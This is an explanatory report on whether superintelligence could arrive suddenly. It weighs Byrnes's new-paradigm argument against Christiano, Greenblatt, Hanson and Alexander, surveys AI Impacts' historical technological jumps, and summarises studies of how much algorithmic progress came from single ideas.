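- Neuroscientists have published perhaps 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. Once someone understands the broad outline, these papers become an overhang, and researchers who get stuck can look up how the brain does it.
- Byrnes can't think of any obstacle that would let the new paradigm become impressive and then hold it short of superintelligence for years.

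He expects the new paradigm to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent within two years, and he does not rule out this happening in a single training run. This doesn't require AI to improve itself, though self-improvement could shorten the time further.

Liron, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, interviewed Byrnes again in early 2026, after AI systems had become much better at programming. Byrnes said that, if pressed, he would admit to some surprise at how much language models could do. He had also stopped predicting that they would "plateau", since a program can keep getting better at one thing without becoming good at anything else, as chess programs do. But he still thought language models would never match people at some things, above all at inventing new fields of knowledge and building on them for years. He doubted that millions of language models, sealed in a box for thousands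 of years with no new data, would develop science and technology from scratch, as humans did.

In the same interview, Byrnes compared language models to aeroplanes and the next paradigm to rockets. Someone who judged inventions by whether they improved aeroplanes would dismiss the heat tiles that protect a spacecraft. He worries that people similarly dismiss important AI research because it doesn't improve language models. If so, people who rely on the usual measurements of AI progress would get no warning of the next paradigm.

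Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly, but not especially soon. In June 2025 he guessed that the new paradigm was probably 5 to 25 years away, though he stressed that nobody knows. He was sceptical of anything under five years because researchers still had so far to go. His argument therefore mainly concerns how much warning people would get. It supports an early date only insofar as someone might find the idea sooner than he expects.

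### Would weaker versions come first?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2018 essay that people will build slightly worse AI before they build incredibly intelligent AI, and that the slightly worse version will already transform the world. Yudkowsky replied to the essay, and the two then debated it in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Christiano expects AI to become gradually more useful in each field, pass the human level at a moderate pace, and speed up AI research well before the end. He also expects companies to spend enormous sums on every promising approach. Big improvements are easier to make in neglected areas, and he expects that nobody will be neglecting AI by the time superintelligence is close.

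Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions will exist but doubts that they will do much. An hour before Fermi's pile went critical, it was nearly critical and gave out very little power. The Wright brothers' prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. No one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of the same ideas and 10% as many transactions.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about chimpanzees, whose brains are similar to ours in most respects but who have made no partial progress toward reaching the Moon. Christiano replies that evolution did not select for the ability to build rockets. Engineers will be trying to make AI useful, so they should find useful partial versions along the way. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison still shows that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once. Both points can be true. Humans show that such a change exists, but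 engineers may reach the same abilities more gradually.

One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that evolution works by small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's method must be a collection of separately useful parts. Another answered that engineers copying the finished design might not add the parts in the order they evolved. People developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. So an idea from neuroscience might bring a more sudden jump than one that AI researchers develop by trial and error.

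The most detailed objections came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He pointed out that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress. Much of how language models work can be explained in about 30 pages, but developing them still took years of research. He also expects early versions of a new paradigm to be inefficient and to work first on huge computer clusters. He therefore expects someone using such a cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine a half-finished new method with language models, so its benefits would arrive gradually.

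Byrnes doubts that such a combination would help. He thinks the cortex's method is the crucial part, and that AI developers already know about most of the brain's other tricks and use the ones that help. Until the crucial part works, language models will be better at everything the new system can do, so few people will notice it.

Greenblatt and Byrnes also draw different lessons from board games. Greenblatt estimates from AlphaZero's results that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes about 30 to 300 times as much computing. That would be a serious obstacle for a company that already uses most of the chips it can get, but someone who starts with one graphics card would need only up to about 300. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much computing the first working version needs, which nobody can measure before it exists.

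Although Greenblatt rejects most of Byrnes's story, he still takes the possibility of a jump seriously. In 2025, he guessed that there was about a 3% chance that a small, poorly equipped team would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, though he called that figure unstable. He also guessed that there was about a 10% chance of a sudden advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, or about 20% including the period after that.

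### Would someone have found it already?

If a much better paradigm existed, one might expect some company to have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely become possible, go unnoticed for years and then arrive suddenly. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. These are weak comparisons for AI, because companies weren't spending billions of dollars a year looking for those inventions. He also says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. If the missing idea is that hard to find, it is less surprising that no company has found it yet, but also less likely that someone will find it in any given year.

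Attempts to replace the transformer provide some direct evidence. A critic commenting on *Foom & Doom 1* listed several rival designs, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, that match it but do not substantially exceed it. The critic concluded that all of them face the same bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. On this view, developers may already have the core of intelligence, and it looks disappointing only because they know how it works. AI Impacts mentions the same possibility when discussing whether one algorithm might be enough. If deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks, is already that algorithm, AI needs more hardware and adjustment.

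Another commenter replied that the overall approach could cause the shared bottleneck. This is reasonable, because developers train all these designs in much the same way, to predict the next piece of text. The results are good evidence against a large gain from a new way of processing text, but weak evidence about a system that learns in some other way.

Byrnes suggested that the core of intelligence might be simple but hard to find, like some mathematical proofs. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize and the certainty of fame. He argued that its proof might not be complicated, since many elegant proofs took great effort to find.

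Seventeen months later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A 76,000-line version appeared on November 25. Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

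The second version is more than 220 times shorter, so the length of the first was a very poor guide to how complicated the proof had to be. But its 76,000 lines would still fill 1,900 pages at 40 lines to a page. Lean needs many details that mathematicians leave out, and people may shorten the proof further, so we can't judge from a line count whether it rests on an elegant idea. The proof confirms that generations of experts can fail to solve a famous problem even when a solution is within reach, but it doesn't yet support Byrnes's suggestion that the solution might be simple. The new algorithm for 3SUM and shortest paths, whose ingredients are decades old, is a better example of a simple solution.

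The way Alpöge found the proof counts against another of Byrnes's predictions. In 2025 Byrnes expected language models to help researchers roughly as search engines and programming tools do, and not to become independent researchers. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but has said that Claude was far ahead by the end. If language models can contribute this much to mathematics, they may also help people find the next paradigm sooner than they would alone. Byrnes considered this possibility and said he wasn't sure it mattered, because he was concerned with the world after the discovery, but it matters a good deal for when the discovery happens.

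A proof is also easier to test than a theory of intelligence, because a computer can check every line. To test a new learning method, researchers have to train a system and see what it can do, and a promising method may fail for years because of a minor mistake. AI's success with the Riemann hypothesis therefore doesn't mean it will soon be as successful at understanding the cortex.

### One project against the rest of the world

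The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any one project could pull far ahead of everyone else. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, recounted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that AI would develop gradually, as farming and industry did, with many people contributing inventions over decades and building on each other's work. In a later review of Bostrom's book, he again questioned how a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world.

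*Superintelligence 6* uses Google to illustrate how hard it is for a project to speed up its own work. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If its staff spend only 0.5% of their working time on the search engine, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives only very slightly sooner. To get a strong feedback loop, a company would have to improve nearly everything its staff do, but most projects rely on the rest of the world for almost all their tools and ideas.

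The same arithmetic applies to a laboratory with a secret insight. If the laboratory does a thousandth of the world's AI research, the insight would have to make its staff about a thousand times as productive for them to match everyone else combined, and this would have to happen before others copied the idea.

Yudkowsky thinks events have contradicted Hanson's view. In the 2021 exchange he cited AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players; AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and the language model GPT-3. He said no earlier system was 90% as good as AlphaFold 2, and that GPT-3 was more general than Hanson's view allowed. These examples show that one company can take a clear lead in a field. But that is far less than out-innovating the rest of the world, and other developers soon had their own language models.

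Byrnes argues instead that the project doesn't need to out-innovate anyone. If the insight is good enough, the system will become superintelligent after a little more work by its human developers, and the system can then do the innovating itself. This avoids the problem of the slow feedback loop, but only by assuming that the insight is enormously powerful to begin with.

Superintelligence could arrive early even if Hanson is right, because his objection is mainly about whether one project could end up with all the power. Byrnes himself expects that tens of thousands of groups will be able to train a superintelligence once people know how the new paradigm works. If the idea spread that quickly, no project would have much of a lead, but superintelligence would still have come early.

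### How new would the paradigm have to be?

Alexander argues that human-level AI need not be far away even if language models never reach it, though people who doubt language models often conclude that it must be. He thinks the timing depends on how different the new paradigm has to be, and he treats the history of AI as a family tree. A successor that kept deep learning but dropped the transformer would have to replace only what researchers have added since 2017, while one that also dropped deep learning would have to replace the work done since about 2010.

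He then uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a certain time can expect to last about as long again. It is nine years since the transformer, so the median wait for an equally big advance is another nine years. For an advance as big as deep learning, it is 16. The chance of a much shorter wait is considerable, and Alexander puts it at 25% within three years for the first and within five for the second. His figures fit a simple formula, in which a is the number of years since the last comparable advance:

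chance of a new advance within t years = t ÷ (a + t)

With a = 9 and t = 3, the result is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. The table gives other values and adds a case that Alexander doesn't calculate, in which the advance is as basic as the multi-layer neural network of 1967.

| An advance as big as | Years since | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer | 9 | 10% | 25% | 36% | 53% |
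| Deep learning | 16 | 6% | 16% | 24% | 38% |
| The multi-layer network | 59 | 2% | 5% | 8% | 14% |

The formula uses only the time since the last advance, and assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between that advance and the next. Alexander thinks that, if anything, it overestimates the wait, because the number of researchers has grown very fast and AI is beginning to help them. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of row. Byrnes's learning method would probably be a bigger change than the transformer, but nobody can say whether it would be as basic as the multi-layer network.

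These figures are the chances of a new paradigm, and superintelligence may need more than one. The transformer was a major advance, but nine years later AI is still short of superintelligence. The chance of an early superintelligence is therefore each figure multiplied by the chance that the next paradigm is enough. If that chance were one in five, the 25% chance within three years would fall to 5%, and allowing time for development would lower it further.

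Alexander doesn't expect a new paradigm to cause a jump. He thinks developers turn to new ideas when more computing power stops improving the old ones, and language models are still improving with more of it. If they ever stop, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try out proposals they already have, and then progress at about the old rate from wherever language models left off. He therefore recommends extending the present trend even if language models turn out not to be enough. If he is right, people would have some warning of a change of paradigm, because language models would stall first. On Byrnes's account there might be no such warning, since the new idea could come from a few little-watched researchers while language models are still improving.

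## How often have technologies jumped, and did ideas cause the jumps?

Alexander expects a new AI paradigm to continue the present trend, while Byrnes expects it to break the trend. Many other technologies have much longer records than AI, so their history offers some evidence about how often trends break and whether new ideas are usually the cause. AI Impacts collected cases and revised its findings between 2015 and 2021.

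### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

The group asked for suggestions on Facebook, Quora and its own website, where it offered between $50 and $500 for a strong example, as Discover reported. It also searched Google Images for graphs with an abrupt rise. It gathered about ninety suggestions and did not fully investigate around fifty of them.

For each remaining case, they needed something measurable with a long enough history. If someone told them that fishing hooks had suddenly become much stronger in 1997, they might look up the strength of hooks, as well as their cost and how many fish one hook could catch. They left out measures that nobody cares about and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas.

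To estimate the past trend, the AI Impacts researchers assumed a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly followed some other shape, and leaned towards the exponential when in doubt. They took the past rate of progress to be the average rate between the latest record and some earlier one, and recalculated it with each new record. They assumed that progress would be faster from then on only after two surprising records in a row.

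A researcher judged whether each jump was robust, meaning a clear departure from an established trend. For example, the group calculated that Columbus's second voyage in 1493 was a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and that the Eiffel Tower was a jump of about 10,000 years in the height of structures. It left both off its list of robust jumps of a century or more because the earlier trends were too unclear.

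The group's totals are confusing because some are counts of events and others are counts of jumps, and one event can cause several jumps. For example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic raised the record speed for both passengers and weapons. The group found 63 events that caused 88 jumps of ten years or more. Ten of the events caused 14 jumps that were both large and robust. Of the other 53, five caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years and 48 caused jumps that were not robust, according to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*. That update gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 at the end. An earlier version of the group's main page had only 68 jumps because the researchers had not finished adding cases.

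### Ten jumps of more than a century

| Year | Event | What jumped | Size in years | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Decision to build bigger |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* steamship | Size of ships | About 400 | Decision to build bigger |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | New route |
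| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | New route |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached by any object | 227 | Decision to build bigger |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | New route |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 | Decision to build bigger, helped by a new theory |
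| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New idea |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | New route |
| 1987 | Ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | New material |

AI Impacts measured the sizes of the jumps but did not sort them by cause. Several could fit more than one cause, but only two of the ten clearly began with a new idea or material.

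Four of the jumps happened mainly because someone decided to build on a much larger scale. Over about 7,000 years, the height of the tallest structures had risen from 5 metres to 13. The Egyptians then built the Pyramid of Djoser, which stood 62.5 metres high, and within about a century they had reached 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. As far as Grace can tell, it was built because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it would be good. Its owners never filled the holds, lost money on it for years and sold it, and nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years. The Paris Gun, which the German army used in the First World War, sent shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile. It could hit nothing smaller than a city and was meant to frighten Parisians.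 Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone had a reason to build it.

An idea did contribute to the George Washington Bridge. Its designer, Othmar Ammann, relied on an unconfirmed theory that a very long deck needs less stiffening because its own weight helps to steady it. The span was about 350 times the thickness of the deck, when a ratio of 60 was normal. But the bridge also joined New York City to New Jersey, and probably few other water crossings were as valuable.

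### Thresholds on the way across the Atlantic

The other four jumps without a new idea all involve crossing the Atlantic. People already used telegraphs on land when a company laid the first ocean cable in 1858. Until then, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The cable carried 98 words in 16 hours and failed after about a month. At that speed, a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship, so the cable was a jump of 2,085 years only for short messages.

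The second cable took another eight years, mostly because investors had lost confidence. Cyrus Field led all five attempts and kept raising money for them, and Grace thinks his persistence may have made fast communication across the ocean possible years earlier. An individual can therefore greatly affect when a jump happens without having a new idea.

Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in 1919, they averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liner.

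The missile had to be an even bigger leap. For most of its flight it is unpowered and follows the path of a thrown ball, so it must go at roughly 7,000 knots to reach the other side. The fastest plane crossing in the group's data was at 288 knots. Grace points out that anyone who followed the steady improvement in rockets could have predicted the jump.

AI could produce jumps in the same way. A system might get steadily better at every part of a job but be unable to finish it until its weakest skill is good enough. Someone who measured only finished jobs would see a sudden jump, and would be wrong to conclude that a new idea had caused it.

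### Nuclear explosives

Nuclear weapons are the strongest historical case for a jump that begins with an idea. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) recounts that nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and that by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful.

From the first gunpowder to the early 1940s, the best explosive went from about half the power of TNT to about twice its power. That is two doublings in around 1,100 years, or one every 550 years. The jump from 2 to 4,500 times the power of TNT was just over 11 more doublings, which would have taken about 6,100 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' more exact data give about 7,000 years.

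If we assume a straight line instead, the same rounded figures give a jump of more than three million years. For a jump this big, the number of years depends almost entirely on the assumed curve, so we can safely conclude only that nobody could have predicted the jump from the old trend.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes the jump in the record for explosives to physics. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while nuclear ones release the far greater energy inside the nucleus, and there was no series of explosives in between. People often attribute the jump to the chain reaction, but Grace considers that a separate matter. In a chain reaction, a small change in the amount of material can suddenly switch one device from inert to active, as it did in Fermi's pile, whereas the record measures how much better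 the best device became.

The idea alone was far from enough to make a bomb. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and around 90% of that went to building factories and producing the nuclear material. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that a few years earlier even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible, and that once governments took the possibility seriously, they thought it worth a significant share of national income. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* attributes the sudden spending to people discovering the weapons only after they were already worth building. This was a kind of overhang, because the United States already had the money and industry to exploit the discovery.

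Rough cost figures give no sign that atomic bombs brought a jump in value for money. AI Impacts estimates that each extra bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800, in 2014 dollars, for every ton of TNT it could replace, or about $111,000 with the project's other costs included. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton, not counting the rest of a conventional bomb.

Byrnes lists nuclear chain reactions as an arguable case of a breakthrough that could have come sooner. In 1934 Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone pursued the idea, and Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann identified the evidence of splitting only in late 1938. Experts therefore missed one of the century's most important discoveries for about four years, even though they already had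 the evidence. An earlier discovery would not necessarily have meant an earlier bomb, since the bomb also depended on wartime spending.

Nuclear fission also resembles the kind of insight that might bring superintelligence early, because it made possible several abilities that had seemed unrelated. It led to power stations and to submarines that can stay under water for months, though these came years after the bomb and each needed its own engineering. AI Impacts lists submarine endurance as another possible jump but has not investigated it. Bombs also kept improving after 1945, and by 1960 the best was 5 million times as powerful as TNT by weight, an average of one doubling every 18 months.

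### High-temperature superconductors

A superconductor is a material that carries electricity with no resistance when it is cold enough. The first one discovered, mercury, works only below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Physicists spent the next 75 years looking for materials that would work at higher temperatures, and the record rose slowly to just under 30 kelvin. Most people understood the standard theory, from 1957, to set a limit of about 30 kelvin.

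From 1983, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller searched for superconductors among oxides instead of the usual metals and alloys. In 1986 they found a ceramic containing copper and oxygen that became superconducting at about 35 kelvin. A year later another group raised the record to 93 kelvin with a related ceramic containing yttrium.

We can reproduce the size of this jump from the figures in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020):

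1. Between 1911 and 1986 the record rose from 4.2 to 35 kelvin, which is 30.8 degrees in 75 years, or 0.41 a year.
2. The step from 35 to 93 is 58 degrees, and at 0.41 a year that would have taken about 141 years.
3. One year had passed since the last record, which leaves a jump of about 140 years.

The discovery of high-temperature superconductivity fits the argument for a modest insight better than any of the other nine cases. The new idea was to look in a class of materials that others had neglected, and it didn't need an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It could also have come sooner, because French chemists had already made and described the kind of ceramic that Bednorz and Müller tested. They had studied it for other purposes and hadn't cooled it far enough to discover that it superconducts.

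Even here there was some warning. The 1986 ceramic was only 26 years ahead of the trend, and Grace does not count that jump as robust because the earlier record was uneven. The ceramic mattered mainly because it contradicted the theory, and anyone who understood this had about a year to prepare for the larger jump.

The effect on everyday life was small. At 93 kelvin, engineers can cool a superconductor with liquid nitrogen, which is much cheaper than the liquid helium they needed before. But that is still about 200 degrees below room temperature, and ceramics are brittle and hard to make into wire. The jump was in one property, and the other obstacles to using the material remained.

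### Penicillin and fertiliser

Some of the most important inventions in history did not cause a jump in anything AI Impacts measured. Penicillin, for example, did not cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, partly because doctors already had an effective drug. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. In a limited search of the literature, Grace found little sign that penicillin worked much better than the older drug in people who finished the treatment, but it was far less unpleasant, so more people presumably finished it.

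The Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser, fell behind the existing trend in energy efficiency. It used about 60% less energy than a method from eight years before, but that method had cut energy use by at least half in two years. Halving every two years would have cut energy use by about 94% over the eight years. The process mattered because it made ammonia cheap enough to use on a large scale, and much of the nitrogen in our bodies has been through it. Farmers took up the fertiliser gradually, and output of a rival source of nitrogen kept growing until 1945, about 30 years after industrial production of Haber ammonia began.

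AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) tentatively withdraws the verdict that this was not a jump, because of a complication in the data. If the verdict is right after all, the case is a reason not to watch only for jumps, since an ordinary improvement can change the world if it is the one that makes something affordable.

### Ideas that came late

Grace leaves open whether jumps come more often from insights or from pushing familiar methods further. The two jumps that clearly came from new ideas both followed major discoveries in basic science. In a quick count, she found about 70 discoveries of similar importance in the twentieth century, so perhaps one in 35 led to a large, robust jump. The true share could be higher, because nobody has checked all 70.

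The list of ten also leaves out most of the cases that bear directly on the question. AI Impacts never investigated several suggestions that were pure ideas, including the simplex algorithm for planning problems and the fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies. For n measurements, the obvious method of doing this takes about n² steps and the fast one takes about n log n, which is roughly 50,000 times fewer for a million measurements. The fast Fourier transform is a much better example of a missed insight than any steamship or pyramid, because Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out the main trick by 1805 and others rediscovered versions of it, but it came into wide use only after James Cooley and John Tukey published it in 1965.

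Aluminium might be another. In one set of figures, its price fell by only $1 a pound in the 15 years before 1887, then from $8 to $0.58 by 1895, after a new way of extracting it with electricity was introduced. That put the price just over a century ahead of where a straight-line trend would have taken it. But other sources disagree with these prices, in some cases by orders of magnitude, so AI Impacts did not count it.

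Byrnes's other examples of ideas that came late are wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and baseball's torpedo bat, and few people were looking for any of them. Luggage makers had no large research laboratories. Bitcoin combined cryptographic methods that were available by the late 1990s, and only a small group with little money had been trying to invent digital cash. Baseball is closer to a well-funded field, because clubs pay analysts to find small advantages, but bat shape was a minor part of that search and the torpedo bat's benefit is hard to measure.

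Superconductors are a better comparison for AI. Physicists had wanted materials that superconduct at higher temperatures for decades, but missed the right ones because a respected theory led them to look elsewhere. AI research has far more money and people than superconductivity research had in 1986, which should make a missed idea less likely. But most of that money goes into one paradigm, so we can infer little from the total about how thoroughly anyone has searched outside it.

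### How rare are jumps?

In AI Impacts' data, the chance of a large, robust jump in a trend averaged 0.1% per year, with every trend weighted equally. Pooling the years from all the trends gives only about 0.02%, because a few trends cover thousands of years in which little happened and few records survive.

Jumps look much less rare when measured against progress instead of time. About 1.4% of new records were large, robust jumps, and on average such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend. If jumps depend on how many attempts people make, a fast-moving field should see more of them per year than a slow one. The evidence for this is mixed. Most of the jumps happened after 1800, when progress was faster and data were better, but seven of the nine robust jumps since 1900 had happened by 1960.

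All these figures come from trends that people suggested because they looked likely to contain jumps. Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this share as a loose upper limit for similar technologies, though it could be too low for some of them because the researchers often had data for only part of a trend's history.

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of technology. AI Impacts distinguished a product's features, which are good to have but not its main purpose, from measures of how well it does its job. For example, a ship's size is a feature, and the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day is a measure of performance.

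| Type of measure | Trends | Jumps of ten years or more per trend | Trends with a jump of a century or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as brightness of light | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Others | 8 | 0.6 | 1 |

These counts include jumps that were not robust. General ability in AI is more like performance than like a feature, which is a reason to expect fewer jumps in it than in the size of ships. But six trends is a very small sample, and jumps in performance are easier to miss because performance is often harder to measure.

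Progress often speeds up after a jump. Grace found that the rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, and anyone who treated the jump as a one-off would fall further behind.

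Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the bias towards dramatic cases. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. Working mostly from the Wikipedia entries, he judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the actual or possible jumps big, including those in printing, radar, aluminium and the transistor.

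Sempere then guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 out of 50, or 8%. That guess has a little support, because AI Impacts had already studied eight of his technologies and found jumps in three, while he thought nearly all eight had big jumps.

To get a yearly rate, he measured how long each technology took to have its first big jump, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. He left out printing because it jumped in 1450. The average was 88 years, so a technology that jumps at some point has roughly a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. Only about one in ten ever has a large, robust jump, so the chance for a technology we know nothing else about is about 0.1% a year.

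This matches AI Impacts' average, but the agreement is partly luck. The way people chose the cases pushes AI Impacts' figure up, while the long, slow centuries in some of the trends push it down. Sempere's figure depends on his own quick judgements, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many. His waiting times ranged from 13 to 163 years, so the average of 88 is a poor guide to any one technology. He guessed that AI has a 30% chance of ever having a large, robust jump and, if it does, about a 2% chance each year, but said he had no principled way of reaching those numbers.

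### Smooth to insiders, sudden to everyone else

One critic of Sempere's work rejected the whole approach, arguing that with enough hindsight and archival research, someone can find a measure on which almost any development was gradual, including the Industrial Revolution. A few specialists may have watched a number rise for years without knowing what it would lead to, but that doesn't help everyone else. European ships improved over centuries, but for people in Japan or Mexico who had never seen one, the change came the day the ships arrived.

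The objection is right that steady progress can surprise outsiders. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, each somewhat better than the last, and its developers saw steady progress. German submarine crews knew little of this secret work, so for them the danger increased abruptly. If an AI company kept its best systems to itself, the public could likewise see a sudden jump where the company had measured steady progress.

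But gradual progress gives people a chance of a warning, and a true jump may not. A government that tracked rocket speeds in the early 1950s could have foreseen the intercontinental missile, but tracking chemical explosives would not have led anyone to expect the atomic bomb. The physicists who understood how much energy splitting a nucleus would release were the most likely to see it coming, and in 1939 some of them tried to warn their governments.

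## How much of AI's progress has come from single ideas?

AI researchers can measure how much a new idea helps more directly than historians of technology can. They train one system with the idea and another without it, then compare how much computing power each needs to reach the same result.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the computing needed for the same result. If an old method needs 300 units of computing to reach a certain score and a new method needs 100, the gain is threefold. A developer with 300 units could instead use the new method to build a better system, about as good as the old method would have produced with 900 units, provided the gain is still threefold at the larger scale.

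Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and estimated in 2024 that better methods had brought a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. This seemed to come from a steady stream of new ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which ideas were responsible.

Researchers took a small modern transformer, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing it needed to perform as well. Most of the changes made little difference. Moving a step that keeps the network's internal signals within a steady range gave the largest gain, 1.87-fold. A newer way of representing word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and changes to the schedule for how fast the network learns gained less than 5%.

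The gains also overlapped. If the separate estimates could simply be multiplied, the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because the parts don't suit each other, so that test would overstate the modern engine's contribution.

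Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so the researchers used estimates from other studies. These covered better training data, better ways of dividing text into pieces, and "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Even with these included, the total was about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### An advantage that grows with scale

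The missing factor makes more sense if some ideas help more when developers use more computing. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can compare each piece of text directly with any earlier piece. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and measured how well they predicted text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

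According to the fitted curves, going from the easy target to the hard one takes about 100 times as much computing for an LSTM, but only about 27 times as much for a transformer. The transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of about 3.7 (100 ÷ 27), from 7.9 at the easy target to about 29 at the hard one.

The other idea whose value grew with scale corrected a mistake. A developer who gets more computing can make the model larger or train it on more text. Influential advice from 2020 was to put most of the extra computing into size. With 100 times as much computing, a developer who followed this advice would make the model about 29 times larger and use only about 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by ten times each. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction took so long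 because the mistake hardly mattered until training runs were very large, and because finding it took a lot of expensive runs.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the computing budget of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, and got a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Because gains multiply, counting doublings is the fair way to divide the credit.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Doublings | Share of the total |
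|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

Two ideas therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. That gain is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's figure of 22,000, and better data or untested improvements may explain the difference.

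### How reliable are these figures?

The extrapolation is very long, since the 2023 budget was roughly 100,000 times larger than that of the largest LSTM run. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. If the gap between the slopes of the two curves is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A looser way of fitting the curves widens that range to between 17-fold and 2.16 million-fold. The two ideas still accounted for most of the gain in every case Gundlach and colleagues tried.

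Better settings for LSTMs might also narrow the gap between them and transformers. Researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers but hardly studied how to scale up LSTMs.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose developers stop inventing anything and just train a larger mixture-of-experts transformer each year. Their methods appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage grows as the models get larger. If the baseline is an ordinary transformer, the gain stays at twofold, so the rate of improvement is zero.

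### How much arrived at once?

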